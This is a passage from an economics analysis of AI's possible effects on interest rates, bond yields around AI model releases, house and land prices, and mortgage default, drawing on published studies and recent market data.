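Rates rise during this phase. An investor who thinks she can earn an extra 5% a year on data centres will lend to others only if the interest rate matches that return, so the rate equals the actual return on capital plus the imagined extra. Owners also cut their consumption to pay for the construction. Their actual returns are low even though interest rates are high.

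The extra return never arrives, and investors gradually stop believing in it. The outcome depends on how much capital they have built by then. In the successful example, they initially expect an extra 5 percentage points a year and take 20 years to halve that estimate, which gives capital time to pass the threshold. The price of each unit of capital then returns to normal, but the data centres remain, and owners are now rich enough to maintain them at a lower return. AI shares can therefore be overpriced at the peak and still leave behind useful capital.

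In the failed example, investors halve the estimate after one year. Capital is still below the threshold then, so its price drops suddenly to a level that makes replacing worn-out equipment unprofitable. The existing equipment wears out over the following years, and the economy returns to where it started. An investor who exposes the overpricing early is right about prices but may prevent an outcome in which both workers and owners would have been richer.

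Although workers own nothing, their wage never falls below its starting level, even if the boom fails. The wage depends on how much conventional capital there is for each unit of labour, human or artificial. That ratio rises before AI arrives, stays constant while AI spreads and rises again after AI reaches its limit. Capitalists bear the whole loss when prices correct.

This reassurance does not apply to a collapse of labour's share. In the example, the share falls by less than five points because AI at its limit adds only 7% to the labour supply. The model also holds fixed how much work each unit of AI capital can do. Its equations imply that doubling this amount would lower the wage by about 21% while AI is spreading, because workers would compete with servers that needed half the capital to do the same work. The model also leaves out unemployment and bank failures, so in a crash workers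 lose only the raises they had gained.

### What bond yields do when a new AI model comes out

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, infer investors' views from the prices of US government bonds. They measure how yields moved from six weeks before to six weeks after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

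Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the drop lasted for the full six weeks after the release. A drop of 0.1 points raises the price of a 30-year bond by about 2%. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which is plausible because outside testers and others sometimes have early access.

Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeat the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days either side of the release, random dates produce a result as extreme as the real one about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days either side, the figure is 13%, which is weak evidence. Over half the releases came in 2025, so many of the windows overlap.

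The result is stronger when good news is separated from bad. On Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, the expected arrival date of general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases (good news) and further away around the other 13 (bad news). Yields fell clearly around good news, and random dates match that result only 0.7% of the time with the shorter window. Yields did not change significantly around bad news. The fall around good news remains statistically significant after removing any single release, but not after removing certain pairs or trios.

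If faster AI progress simply meant faster growth for everyone, yields should have risen with AI releases, but they fell. Under the Ramsey formula, with a curvature of 2, the fall implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases that adds up to about 1.5 points, which would mean that investors had become very pessimistic about the economy while AI was improving. The same model could also explain the fall if each release cut the annual probability of extinction, or of a world so abundant that money stopped mattering, by about 0.1 percentage points. That is hard to believe of a release that brought general AI closer.

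Maresca's explanation fits better, since good news for AI could be bad news for the people who hold bonds. The saving of the rich is another possible explanation, and Caballero cites the result in support of his model. But in his model, rates rise during the boom and fall only later, whereas yields on inflation-protected bonds fell most at short maturities when the news was good. If shareholders were saving gains from good AI news, share prices should also have risen, but neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much more than they did around random dates. Shares are volatile enough to hide a modest gain, so this does not rule the explanation out.

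Other economists suggest that faster growth would make US government debt safer, which would also lower its yield. The price of insuring that debt against default showed no clear pattern around the releases, so there is little evidence for this.

Interest rates may also depend on who owns the new technology. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fall after the release of closed models, which only their developer can run, but rise after the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is consistent with closed models concentrating the gains among a few owners and open ones spreading them, although both groups of releases are small and the difference between them could have many causes.

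Long-term bonds protect a worker only if yields fall as AI gets closer to replacing her, because the bonds then gain value as her job becomes less secure. The protection is small so far. An accountant with $100,000 in 30-year bonds would gain about $2,000 if yields fell by 0.1 percentage points, and $52,000 if they fell by two points. If growth and investment outweigh the saving of the rich and yields rise by two points, she would lose $31,000, possibly in the same years as she loses her salary.

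## House prices and land values when wages no longer set demand

Robots could make houses cheaper to build, but they cannot make more land beside a harbour or a good school. *Income Distribution and Housing Prices* (Määttänen and Terviö, 2013) cites estimates that land made up 31% of the value of detached houses in Houston and 76% in Boston in 2004. If construction costs halved and land kept its price, a typical Houston house would lose about 35% of its value and a Boston house 12%.

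Falling construction costs might raise the price of land where no more houses can be built. Suppose a house sells for $480,000 and the building would cost $240,000 to replace. Then construction costs halve. If builders can use cheap farmland nearby, competition lowers the price of new and existing houses by $120,000. If planning rules or the coast leave no room for more houses, the same buyers compete for the same number of homes. The house still sells for $480,000, and the land under it rises in value from $240,000 to $360,000.

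When housing demand falls, most of the lost value comes from the land. If house prices drop 20% while buildings are still worth what they cost to replace, land loses 26% of its value in Boston and 65% in Houston. Prices can also drop below the cost of building. Nobody builds then, but existing houses last for decades, so houses in a town that has lost its jobs can stay cheap for a long time.

### From rent to price

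A home's price depends on its rent and on the user cost of housing, which is the yearly cost of owning a home per dollar of its price:

**User cost = interest + property tax + upkeep − expected appreciation**

**Price = yearly rent / user cost**

Interest counts as a cost even for a buyer who pays cash, because she gives up the return she could have earned elsewhere. If interest is 4%, tax 1%, upkeep 2% and expected appreciation 2%, the annual user cost is 5% of the home's price. A home that would rent for $24,000 a year is then worth $480,000.

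| What changes | Rent | User cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $24,000 | 5% | $480,000 |
| Interest rates rise two points | $24,000 | 7% | $343,000 |
| Rent falls 20% | $19,200 | 5% | $384,000 |
| Both of these | $19,200 | 7% | $274,000 |
| Interest rates and expected appreciation both rise two points | $24,000 | 5% | $480,000 |
| Only expected appreciation rises two points | $24,000 | 3% | $800,000 |

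The last row shows how a housing boom could reverse even if rents and mortgage rates didn't change. If buyers paid $800,000 and then stopped expecting the extra appreciation, the price would fall 40%.

A collapse of labour's share would change rents over many years, but buyers would react as soon as they saw it coming. The next table values the same home assuming its rent grows in line with somebody's income for the length of the path, then by 2% a year. Interest, tax and upkeep stay at 7% of the price.

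| Whose income the rent follows | Yearly rent growth | Price today | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers on the fast path | −3.8% for 10 years | $310,000 | −35% |
| Workers on the slow path | 2.5% for 20 years | $514,000 | +7% |
| The whole economy on the fast path | 6% for 10 years | $652,000 | +36% |
| Owners of capital on the fast path | 11.8% for 10 years | $1,020,000 | +112% |

On the fast path, a home in a town of wage earners loses a third of its value before most of them have lost any pay, while a home whose rent follows the income of capital owners more than doubles in price. Rents rarely follow incomes this closely, and interest rates would probably change too, so the direction of these price changes is more informative than their size.

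Tenants and landlords may also belong to different groups. Tenants' wages limit the rent, but investors decide how many years' rent to pay for a home. If the rent fell 20% and rich investors with few other places to put their savings accepted a user cost of 4%, the home would still sell for $480,000.

### Who sets the price of each home

During San Diego's housing boom, homes worth $200,000 in 2000 gained 17% a year after inflation over the next five years, while homes worth $500,000 gained 12%. A change in interest rates would not explain this gap if every buyer had the same user cost, because it would change all house prices by the same percentage.

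Landvoigt, Piazzesi and Schneider (2015), in *The Housing Market(s) of San Diego*, explain the gap by giving each type of home its own user-cost equation, which reflects the borrowing costs and risk premium of only the people who buy that type. Cheaper credit made the most difference to poorer households, who struggled to find a down payment. These households bought the cheapest homes, so prices rose most at the bottom of the market. Low-quality homes also made up a larger share of sales in 2005 than in 2000, so some went to richer buyers than before, which pushed their prices up further. Prices of cheap homes fell the most in the bust that followed.

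In this model, prices depend on the people who move, and many of them are young. In 2005, people aged 35 or under headed 46% of San Diego households that had recently moved and 14% of those that had stayed. Young buyers have modest savings and decades of pay ahead of them. If they expected AI to cut that pay, the homes they usually buy could lose value even if older owners' finances stayed sound.

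Määttänen and Terviö show how a change in incomes spreads through a city. In their model every household owns one home, and richer households live in better ones. Prices build up from the bottom:

**Price of a home = price of the next home down + what its occupant will pay for the extra quality**

The price of the cheapest home depends on what its occupant could get outside the city, so the model takes it as given. In the main version, the amount people will pay for extra quality rises with roughly the square of their income. The table applies this rule to an invented city with five homes, where AI lowers most people's income by 20% and raises the richest household's by 50%.

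| Home | Change in occupant's income | Paid for extra quality | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | −20% | – | $200,000, unchanged |
| Second | −20% | $100,000 → $64,000 | $300,000 → $264,000 |
| Third | −20% | $120,000 → $77,000 | $420,000 → $341,000 |
| Fourth | −20% | $180,000 → $115,000 | $600,000 → $456,000 |
| Best | +50% | $400,000 → $900,000 | $1,000,000 → $1,356,000 |

The best home gains 36% while the fourth loses 24%. The best home would have reached $1.5 million if the others had kept their prices, but its occupant could move to the second-best home, which has become cheaper. If her income had risen by only 15%, her home would have fallen to $985,000 even though she was richer. A change in one home's price affects only the prices of better homes, so if the richest household becomes richer still, none of its neighbours will pay more for their own homes.

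Määttänen and Terviö apply the model to six US metropolitan areas. They compare the prices it predicts from actual 2007 incomes with the prices it predicts if every income had grown at the local average rate since 1998. In five of the six areas, greater inequality lowered prices for the cheapest 80% to 90% of homes and raised prices for the rest. The average effect ranged from −9.9% in Tampa to +0.6% in Houston, where the lowest incomes had grown faster than average. Gains near the top never exceeded about 12%.

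These results come from a model that keeps the population and the housing stock fixed, and they cover a much smaller change than the fast path. The housing survey does not report the exact values of the most expensive 3% of homes, so the estimates leave out the houses that the owners of AI companies would buy. The model also gives every household exactly one home, so rich investors cannot buy up mid-priced homes and rent them out.

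### Land as the scarce factor

If AI capital multiplies while the amount of land stays the same, land could become one of the things that hold the economy back. How much landowners would gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else. Suppose land receives 10% of output and all other inputs double:

| Elasticity of substitution | Change in land rent | Land's share of output |
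|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +231% | 10% → 18% |
| 1.25 | +65% | 10% → 9% |

Land rents rise in both cases because each plot has more machines and buildings on it. But with the higher elasticity, landowners' income grows more slowly than that of the owners of other assets.

*Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation* (Hirano and Toda, 2024) cites estimates above 1 for how easily developers can substitute a taller building for a larger plot: 1.16 for homes and 1.39 for commercial property in one Pennsylvania county, and about 1.25 for Chicago and Berlin. These estimates are weaker evidence on whether an economy full of data centres and power stations could economise on land to the same degree.

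Rich people may also want land to store their wealth. It lasts, thieves cannot carry it off, and competitors cannot make a better version of the same plot, as they could with an AI company's product. Real estate already makes up more than half of household wealth in 27 of the 29 rich countries that Hirano and Toda compare. If owners of capital save much of their extra income, as the saving-glut argument assumes, some of those savings would probably go into land.

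### Land prices that outrun land's income

Hirano and Toda prove that land can become permanently more expensive than its future rents justify. In their model, people work when young, spend part of their wages and put the rest into land. When they are old they collect the rent and sell the land to the next generation of workers. The price therefore depends on what the young can afford:

**Land price = fraction of wages saved × wages**

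If labour becomes more productive every year and land does not, wages rise and the land price rises with them. When the elasticity of substitution between land and labour is above 1, rents grow more slowly than wages because the economy relies less and less on land, so the ratio of land price to rent keeps rising. With an elasticity of 1.25 and labour productivity growing 2% a year faster than land's, the ratio grows by about 0.4% a year, which would take it from 20 to 30 in a century.

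Hirano and Toda call land overvalued when its price exceeds the present value of all its future rents. Buyers still act sensibly in paying the excess, because the next generation will earn more and pay it too. In the model, this overvaluation persists and is the only possible outcome. The excess can rise and fall with productivity, which would look like a series of land booms and busts.

The published version, *Unbalanced growth and land overvaluation* (2025), extends the result to cities, where land becomes overvalued if productivity grows faster in construction than in land. Cheap robot builders could therefore push land prices further above what rents justify. *Housing Bubbles with Phase Transitions* (Hirano and Toda, 2025) presents a model in which housing bubbles first become possible and then unavoidable as home buyers' incomes rise.

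The model needs rising wages to make land prices soar, so it does not predict that AI will have this effect. If total wages fell by 32%, as on the fast path, and workers saved the same fraction of them, the land price would also fall by 32%, even if rents were rising. Owners of AI capital could replace workers as the buyers of land, but the model has no machines, and nobody in it saves out of profits. Hirano and Toda also point out that if people can store wealth in several assets, the theory determines only the total overvaluation. The excess could end up in gold, cryptocurrency or AI shares, leaving land cheap.

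### Why land could lose value

Much city land is expensive because it is close to jobs. Suppose an accountant pays $12,000 a year more in rent than she would in a small town because her office is downtown. At a user cost of 5%, that extra rent accounts for $240,000 of the price of her home. If AI takes over accounting, she no longer needs to live near the office. She might still pay something to live near friends, restaurants or her children's school, so not all of the $240,000 is at risk.

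Better transport could also make land less scarce. If people were willing to travel twice as far because they could sleep or work in self-driving cars, the area within reach of a city centre would quadruple, assuming there was land in every direction. Landowners at the edge would gain, while those near the centre would lose. If robots made tower blocks cheap to build and planning rules allowed them, owners of scarce plots would also lose pricing power.

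Remote work is a partial test of what happens when people no longer need to live near their jobs. The trade publication National Mortgage Professional reports an estimate that each additional percentage point of workers doing their jobs remotely raised US house prices by 0.93%. Remote work increased demand for housing, which counts against the idea that homes in general lose value when location matters less. However, remote workers kept their salaries and often needed a spare room to work in, whereas people who lose their jobs would have neither that income nor that need.

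These arguments apply to different kinds of land. On the fast path, land valued for its sea view or rich neighbours could rise in price, while land valued for a short commute to an office tower could fall. A national land price index would not show this difference.

### San Francisco during the AI boom

The best-known current example of AI's effect on housing is the area around San Francisco, where many AI companies are based. *Bay Area Luxury Home Prices Have Jumped 13% Since Launch of ChatGPT*, by the estate agency Redfin, groups postal areas by their median sale price in 2023 and tracks prices in each group for the two years after ChatGPT's release. Redfin found that prices rose 13.4% in the most expensive 5% of areas and 6.3% in the next most expensive group. Prices fell in the cheapest 5%, by 3.8% according to Angelo (2026) in *AI is quietly splitting the housing market in two*. Between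 2020 and 2022, prices had risen by about 20% in every group.

New York showed the opposite pattern, with the slowest growth in its most expensive areas. This makes it less likely that the Bay Area's split merely reflects advantages rich buyers had everywhere, such as stock market gains or the ability to pay cash while mortgage rates were high. In Los Angeles, the expensive areas did only slightly better than the rest.

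Seattle fits this explanation less well. Amazon and Microsoft have their headquarters in or near the city, yet its luxury home prices grew at about the same pace as prices in two of the cheaper groups. Either AI money is unusually concentrated around San Francisco, or something else is also driving prices there.

Redfin says its analysis does not establish causation. It compares median sale prices, which can change when the mix of homes being sold changes, whereas Landvoigt and colleagues followed the same homes over time. The fall in prices at the bottom of the market may also have little to do with AI. Redfin's chief economist told Angelo that many of the cheapest homes need major repairs or are flats with high monthly fees.

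The boom grew stronger in 2026. Redfin reports that the median price in the San Francisco metropolitan area rose 14.4% in the year to March, the largest increase among the 50 most populous US metropolitan areas, to a record $1.7 million. In another 2026 comparison, Redfin puts the median luxury price at $6.8 million, up 9% in a year, while mid-priced homes gained only 0.1%. If mid-priced homes gained that little, the overall median probably rose partly because expensive homes made up a larger share of sales.

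The median home price in the city itself rose 25% in the year to September, according to the estate agency Compass, cited in Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'*. Prices rose most in a few upscale neighbourhoods. In June, 44 homes sold for at least $1 million above the asking price.

Rents have risen too, which Määttänen and Terviö's model helps to explain. In the model, cheaper homes are unaffected when existing rich residents get richer. But when rich newcomers arrive, each takes a home that somebody else would have had, and that person moves one home down. Every home then has a richer occupant, so even the cheapest homes rise in price, and the poorest residents may have to leave. Michigan Public describes AI workers in their twenties who can easily afford $10,000 a month. It also describes a couple working in healthcare who saw other applicants bid up the rent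 on a flat by $500 and then by another $500 before they could view it, so the couple's pay bought less housing even though it had not fallen.

San Francisco shows that a sudden concentration of income can raise the price of scarce homes within a few years. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a collapse in labour's share, because many of the buyers are employees. One estate agent told Redfin about AI workers receiving $1 million bonuses, which count as labour income to the extent that companies pay them in cash. AI has brought gains to a few people in the city without a general fall in wages, so we cannot use its experience to estimate how far prices would drop in places where most people lost pay.

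### House prices where jobs disappeared

The closest evidence comes from places that lost factory jobs. *Location, Location, Location* (Feng, Jaimovich and colleagues, 2022) uses tens of millions of US home sales to compare local labour markets. Between 2001 and 2006, house prices grew 4.7% a year more slowly in areas where manufacturing's share of employment had been 10 percentage points higher. This was during a national housing boom, so prices in many of these areas still rose, but by less than elsewhere.

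The prices of cheap homes fell furthest behind. Feng and colleagues compare an area with a fairly high manufacturing share with one where the share was 6.7 points lower. In the area with more manufacturing, prices grew about 4.6% a year more slowly for the cheapest third of homes and 3.0% more slowly for the most expensive third. Manufacturing workers were more likely to live in the cheaper homes, so the pattern fits the idea that each home's price depends on the people who would buy it.

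Feng and colleagues estimate the effect of income itself by predicting local wage growth from each area's earlier mix of industries and national trends in those industries. They find that a 1% rise in wage income goes with a 0.77% rise in house prices. If the same ratio applied to the 32% fall in total wages on the fast path, house prices would be roughly 25% lower than otherwise. The estimate assumes that an area's earlier industries affected its house prices only through wages, and establishing causes was not the paper's main aim. By 2015 the average house-price gap between areas in the same part of the country had disappeared, although the cheapest homes in manufacturing areas still lagged.

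The evidence on Chinese import competition is less consistent. Feler and Senses, in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, find that house prices fell relative to other places in areas where imports from China reduced demand for workers. Local governments there depend heavily on property and sales taxes, so they lost revenue and had less to spend on services such as schools. Worse services could then deter buyers and lower prices further. VoxChina's *Magnification of the “China Shock” Through the U.S. Housing Market* also finds smaller price rises in areas with more import competition, but a housing boom that varied between regions was under way at the same time. With detailed controls for regional trends and local industries, the effect of imports on US house prices becomes statistically insignificant.

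Industrial robots still affect house prices after applying the same controls. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered local house prices by about 3.5%. Robots and imports both destroyed factory jobs, but robots also reduced employment in local services and the number of people moving into the affected areas. AI that directly replaced office workers might deter newcomers even more, since educated workers move between cities more readily than others.

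In Chinese cities, by contrast, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) find that one more robot per 10,000 workers raised local house prices by about 3%. Robot adoption attracted highly skilled migrants who needed homes, and local governments' reliance on land for revenue strengthened the effect. Automation can therefore raise or lower a city's house prices, depending on whether it draws in well-paid workers or drives them away.

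None of these comparisons can measure what would happen if wages fell everywhere at once. Part of the price gap between a declining town and a growing one arises because people choose to live in the growing one, but moves within a country don't reduce its total population. A national fall in prices could therefore be smaller than the local estimates suggest. But a town that lost its factory in 2003 still had buyers, lenders and taxpayers elsewhere whose incomes were growing. If their pay fell too, less outside money would be available to support prices, and forced sales by borrowers who could no longer pay could push prices down further.

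## Mortgage default and the value of homes as collateral

A mortgage lender relies on the borrower's pay and, if that stops, on the price the home would fetch. An accountant who loses her job in a prosperous city can sell her home and clear the debt. If her home loses value while she still has her job, she can keep paying. A collapse of labour's share could remove both safeguards at once, because potential buyers would be losing pay too.

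Suppose 5% of a country's borrowers lose their jobs and 10% owe more than their homes are worth. If the two are unrelated, 0.5% of borrowers are in both groups. If jobs disappear only in towns where house prices have already dropped, that share could be as high as 5%.

### When the lender loses money

Take a $400,000 loan on a $600,000 home. If selling the home costs 6% of the price, the lender gets its money back as long as

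**Price × (1 − 0.06) is at least $400,000**

The price can fall by about 29%, to $425,500, before the lender loses anything. A recent buyer who put 10% down on the same home owes $540,000, so the lender loses money if the price falls by more than 4.3%.

| Fall in price | Sale proceeds after costs | Loss on $400,000 loan | Loss on $540,000 loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $564,000 | None | None |
| 10% | $507,600 | None | $32,400 |
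| 25% | $423,000 | None | $117,000 |
| 35% | $366,600 | $33,400 | $173,400 |

The last two rows match the earlier estimates of how far house prices could fall on the fast path if they followed wages.

The table understates the lender's losses, because a borrower in default stops paying interest and the lender has to pay lawyers and maintain the house. With a year of unpaid interest at 6% and $16,000 of these other costs, a 22% fall in the house's price is enough to cause a loss on the smaller loan, and the lender loses money on the larger loan even if the price has not fallen.

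A borrower whose home has fallen in price by less than the 29% threshold can sell it, repay the loan and keep the difference. If the price has fallen by more, she has to add her own money to repay the loan, which is difficult without a salary.

### Why borrowers stop paying

Most people who owe more than their home is worth, which is called negative equity, keep paying their mortgage. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2008), in *Negative Equity and Foreclosure*, used property records to follow Massachusetts home buyers through a slump in which prices fell 22.7%. They estimate that 100,300 owners had negative equity at the end of 1991, and that only 6.4% of them lost their homes to foreclosure over the next three years.

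They explain this with the double-trigger account, in which a foreclosure requires both negative equity and a cash problem such as a lost job. An owner who has equity can sell if she runs out of money. An owner who has no equity but still has a salary often has a financial reason to stay, because the price may recover:

**Value of staying = rent saved − mortgage payment + (chance of recovery × gain if price recovers) / (1 + borrower's interest rate)**

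Suppose the mortgage costs $11,000 a year more than renting a similar home. If prices recover next year, the owner can sell for $25,000 more than she owes.

| Chance of recovery | Borrower's interest rate | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | +$900 |
| 50% | 20% | −$600 |
| 20% | 5% | −$6,200 |

The borrower in the second row is living on a credit card, perhaps because she has lost her job, so money next year is worth less to her. The borrower in the third row has no cash problem, but she doubts that prices will recover. If AI permanently cut pay in a town, many owners might share her doubts, and even those who could afford their mortgage payments would have a reason to stop making them.

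Economists have long disagreed about how often borrowers default for that reason alone. In older theories, default depended only on things like house prices and interest rates, not on the borrower's own circumstances. *Mortgage-Default Research and the Recent Foreclosure Crisis* describes how the wave of foreclosures after 2007 encouraged economists to combine those theories with the double-trigger account. Estimates of the share of defaults in that period that were purely strategic ranged from 30% to 70%.

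These estimates may be too high because loan records can show that a borrower had negative equity but rarely show misfortunes such as a spouse's illness. Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, address this by linking the mortgages and bank accounts of 3.2 million JPMorgan Chase customers between 2007 and 2015.

Their benchmark is people who defaulted although they still had equity. Walking away would have cost these owners money, so Ganong and Noel assume that some adverse life event made them default. Around the time of their third missed payment, their monthly income was lower than a year earlier by an average of 93% of a mortgage payment. If defaulters with negative equity were simply walking away, their income should have held up as well as that of all borrowers with negative equity, which fell by only 1% of a payment. It actually fell by 87% of a payment,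 so

**Share of these defaults that required a life event = (87 − 1) / (93 − 1) = about 94%**

Ganong and Noel then estimate how many defaults negative equity causes, using regional differences in how sharply house prices rise and fall. This gives a full split of the causes of default among people with negative equity:

| What caused the default | Share |
|---|---|
| Life event alone | 70% |
| Life event and negative equity together | 24% |
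| Negative equity alone | 6% |

Eliminating negative equity would have prevented 30% of these defaults, while eliminating life events would have prevented 94%. Life events here are anything other than negative equity that can make a borrower default, including illness and divorce as well as job loss.

The 70% figure seems to contradict Foote and colleagues, who say that a foreclosure needs both triggers, partly because the two studies measure different things. Ganong and Noel count a default after three missed payments, whereas Foote and colleagues count completed foreclosures. An owner with equity can fall behind and still sell before the lender takes her home. Lost income is the main reason people stop paying, but the home's price largely determines whether the lender loses money.

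Many people keep paying their mortgage after losing a job. *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?* (Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues) finds that households with an unemployed head are about three times as likely to default as those with an employed head. But even among households with an unemployed head or spouse and savings of less than one mortgage payment, 81% were up to date on their mortgage. Some of them presumably borrowed from relatives or cut other spending until they found work. These stopgaps would run out if the work never came back, so default rates from ordinary unemployment probably understate the defaults that would follow the loss of a whole profession.

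Very deep negative equity may also lead borrowers to default even when they can afford to pay. *The Depth of Negative Equity and Mortgage Default Decisions* finds that the median borrower does not walk away for purely financial reasons until she owes 62% more than the home is worth. For the buyer who put 10% down, the price would have to fall 44% to reach that point. Ganong and Noel see little strategic default until the loan is more than twice the home's value. To reproduce this in a standard model, they have to assume that defaulting hurts as much as permanently losing a quarter of one's consumption. Nobody knows whether borrowers would be equally reluctant if they expected prices never to recover.

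### A lost job and a lost profession

A lender can help a borrower through a spell of unemployment by offering forbearance, which lets her pause or reduce payments and make them up later with interest. The monthly payment on the $400,000 loan, at 6% over 30 years, is about $2,400. If the accountant pays nothing for a year, her debt grows to about $425,000. Spreading it over the remaining 29 years raises the payment to about $2,580, which she can probably manage if she returns to her old salary.

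If AI has taken over accounting and the borrower can afford only half the old payment, pausing payments only adds to her debt. Half the payment would support a loan of less than $200,000, so the lender would have to write off more than half of what she owed. Even if the home's price had fallen 25%, the lender could recover nearly all its money by foreclosing and selling, so it would have little reason to agree. She would have done better to sell before the price fell and keep $164,000 after costs.

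The lender also has to consider borrowers who don't need help. Foote and colleagues compare what it gains and loses by permanently reducing everyone's debt:

**Lender's gain = (foreclosures avoided × loss on each) − (loans repaid × reduction on each)**

Suppose a lender's borrowers each owe $540,000 and house prices have fallen 25%, so each foreclosure would cost the lender $117,000. If 6.4% of the borrowers would otherwise lose their homes, as in Massachusetts, the lender can afford to cut each debt by at most about $7,500, even if this prevents every foreclosure. If half would, it can afford to cut each debt by up to $58,500. Even that cut would lower the payment by only 11%, which is too little for most people who have permanently lost a salary.

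Forbearance costs lenders less, because borrowers who can pay have little reason to ask for it. It can work well when jobs return, as they did in the pandemic. At Fannie Mae, a company that guarantees many US mortgages, the share of loans at least three payments late or in foreclosure reached 3.32% in August 2020, according to McBride's *Fannie and Freddie* (2026). This figure includes borrowers whose lenders had agreed to pause their payments. By September 2026 the share had fallen to 0.62%. Its peak after the housing crash was 5.59%.

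### How falling collateral spreads the damage

A mortgaged home is collateral, which means the lender can take and sell it if the borrower does not repay. A fall in its value can also hurt people who have never missed a payment.

In a town of 1,000 homes, perhaps 50 are sold in a normal year. If 5% of owners have to sell because they have lost their jobs, another 50 homes come onto the market while fewer people can afford to buy. Prices drop further, and some neighbours who could have sold and repaid their loans no longer can. If they then lose their jobs, the lender may have to sell their homes as well.

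This process can stop before it ruins a whole region. In Massachusetts, house prices stopped falling in 1993, although foreclosures did not return to their 1990 level until the end of 1999. But pay was not shrinking nationally, as it does on the fast path, so buyers' incomes could recover.

Lenders can make house prices fall further by requiring larger down payments. A buyer with $60,000 in savings can afford a $600,000 home if the bank requires 10% down, but only a $300,000 home if it requires 20%. Banks might also shorten their loans. A bank that doubts accountants will have work in 30 years might offer them only 15-year mortgages. At the same interest rate, an accountant paying $2,400 a month could then borrow $284,000 instead of $400,000. House prices could therefore fall even if no accountants had lost their jobs.

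People also borrow against their homes to pay for other things. If a bank allows total debt of up to 80% of a home's value, an owner who owes $400,000 on a $600,000 home can borrow another $80,000. If the home's price falls 15%, she can borrow only $8,000, even though she is not close to default. If she had planned to retrain or start a small business with the money, she loses that option when she may need it most. Local shops lose sales, and their owners may be unable to borrow against their own homes to stay open.

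Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, whose estimates of returns on human wealth appeared earlier, connect collateral to share prices in another 2005 paper, *Housing Collateral, Consumption Insurance, and Risk Premia*. People in their model would like to insure one another against bad luck at work. But someone who breaks a promise to pay loses only her home and keeps her future earnings, so nobody will accept a promise from her that her home does not back. How much insurance people can get depends on

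**Collateral ratio = housing wealth / human wealth**

When the ratio is low, people have to bear more of the risk to their own pay. This makes them less willing to take other risks, so the risk premium on shares rises and share prices fall. In US data, a fall in the ratio predicts higher stock returns afterwards, as we would expect if investors required a higher premium.

The model's implications for a collapse of labour's share are less clear, because the ratio also includes human wealth. If house prices fell in line with wages, both parts of the ratio would shrink by about the same percentage and the ratio would hardly change. If owners of capital bid up the price of land, the ratio would rise, and the model would predict a lower risk premium.

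However, the ratio counts the whole value of a home without subtracting the mortgage, which does not shrink when the price falls. After a 35% drop, the $600,000 home is worth $390,000 and its owner still owes $400,000, so she has nothing left to pledge. If AI also made careers riskier, people would want more insurance when they were less able to get it. The risk premium could then rise even if the ratio did not change, though by how much is unknown.

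### Who is exposed in the United States

US mortgage data do not yet show trouble among white-collar borrowers. *MBA* (McBride, 2026) quotes the Mortgage Bankers Association's survey for the third quarter of 2026, which measures the share of loans at least one payment late, excluding those in foreclosure.

| Type of loan | Late, third quarter of 2026 | Change over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional (no government insurance) | 2.73% | +0.11 points |
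| Guaranteed by the Department of Veterans Affairs | 5.00% | +0.50 points |
| Insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) | 11.74% | +0.96 points |
| All | 4.42% | +0.43 points |

The FHA mainly serves people who can make only small down payments, so its borrowers have little equity to protect them. The association's Marina Walsh points to pay that lags inflation, falling savings and the end of pandemic-era relief, and does not mention AI.

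Other borrowers are showing some early signs of strain. The share of loans 30 to 59 days late at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac rose 0.13 percentage points in the second quarter (Finkelstein 2026, *Conforming short-term delinquencies spike in second quarter*). The New York Fed also found more mortgages entering early delinquency in the third quarter, but the flow into serious delinquency remained "low by historical standards" (Derby 2026, *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*).

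*Q3 Update* (McBride, 2026) argues that the United States will not see a surge of foreclosures followed by cascading price falls, because lenders have been careful and most homeowners have substantial equity. *Q3 NY Fed Report* (McBride, 2026) shows that a large majority of recent mortgages went to people with credit scores above 760, and almost none to people with scores below 620.

Borrowers' equity would protect most lenders against a moderate fall in house prices. Their credit scores are less reassuring. A high score reflects past repayment, which is easier with a steady professional salary, but doesn't predict whether AI will end that salary. Banks can avoid people with poor payment records, but many careful borrowers could still struggle to repay at the same time if they work in the same threatened professions.

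Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would share the losses with banks, because they buy mortgages from lenders, package them for investors and guarantee the payments. The borrowers whose mortgages they guarantee include many salaried professionals. Fannie Mae held 5,475 repossessed homes at the end of the third quarter, 22% more than a year earlier but still well below the pre-pandemic level.

### Stress tests

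Anderson and Kogler, of the mortgage analytics firm RiskSpan, tested how about 500,000 mortgages worth $196 billion would fare under AI job losses. They took the national rise in unemployment and fall in house prices from the 2008 financial crisis and redistributed them so that places where AI could affect the most work had the largest changes.

The share of loans expected to default over time rose from 3.6% to 7.4%, and losses rose from 0.5% to 2.2% of the total. Losses grew faster than defaults because the lender recovered less from each sale. These figures imply that the average loss on a defaulted loan rose from about 14% to 30% of its value.

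| Loan as share of home's value | Defaults without the shock | Defaults with the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | 0.96% | 2.24% |
| Over 80% | 5.97% | 12.62% |

Less than 5% of the lending was for more than 80% of the home's value, and roughly half was for less than 60%, which kept total losses down. Defaults rose most in cities such as Washington, San Francisco, Boston and Seattle, but only because Anderson and Kogler had assigned those cities the largest shocks. They based the geography on the Brookings Institution's exposure scores, which also count jobs in which AI might make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

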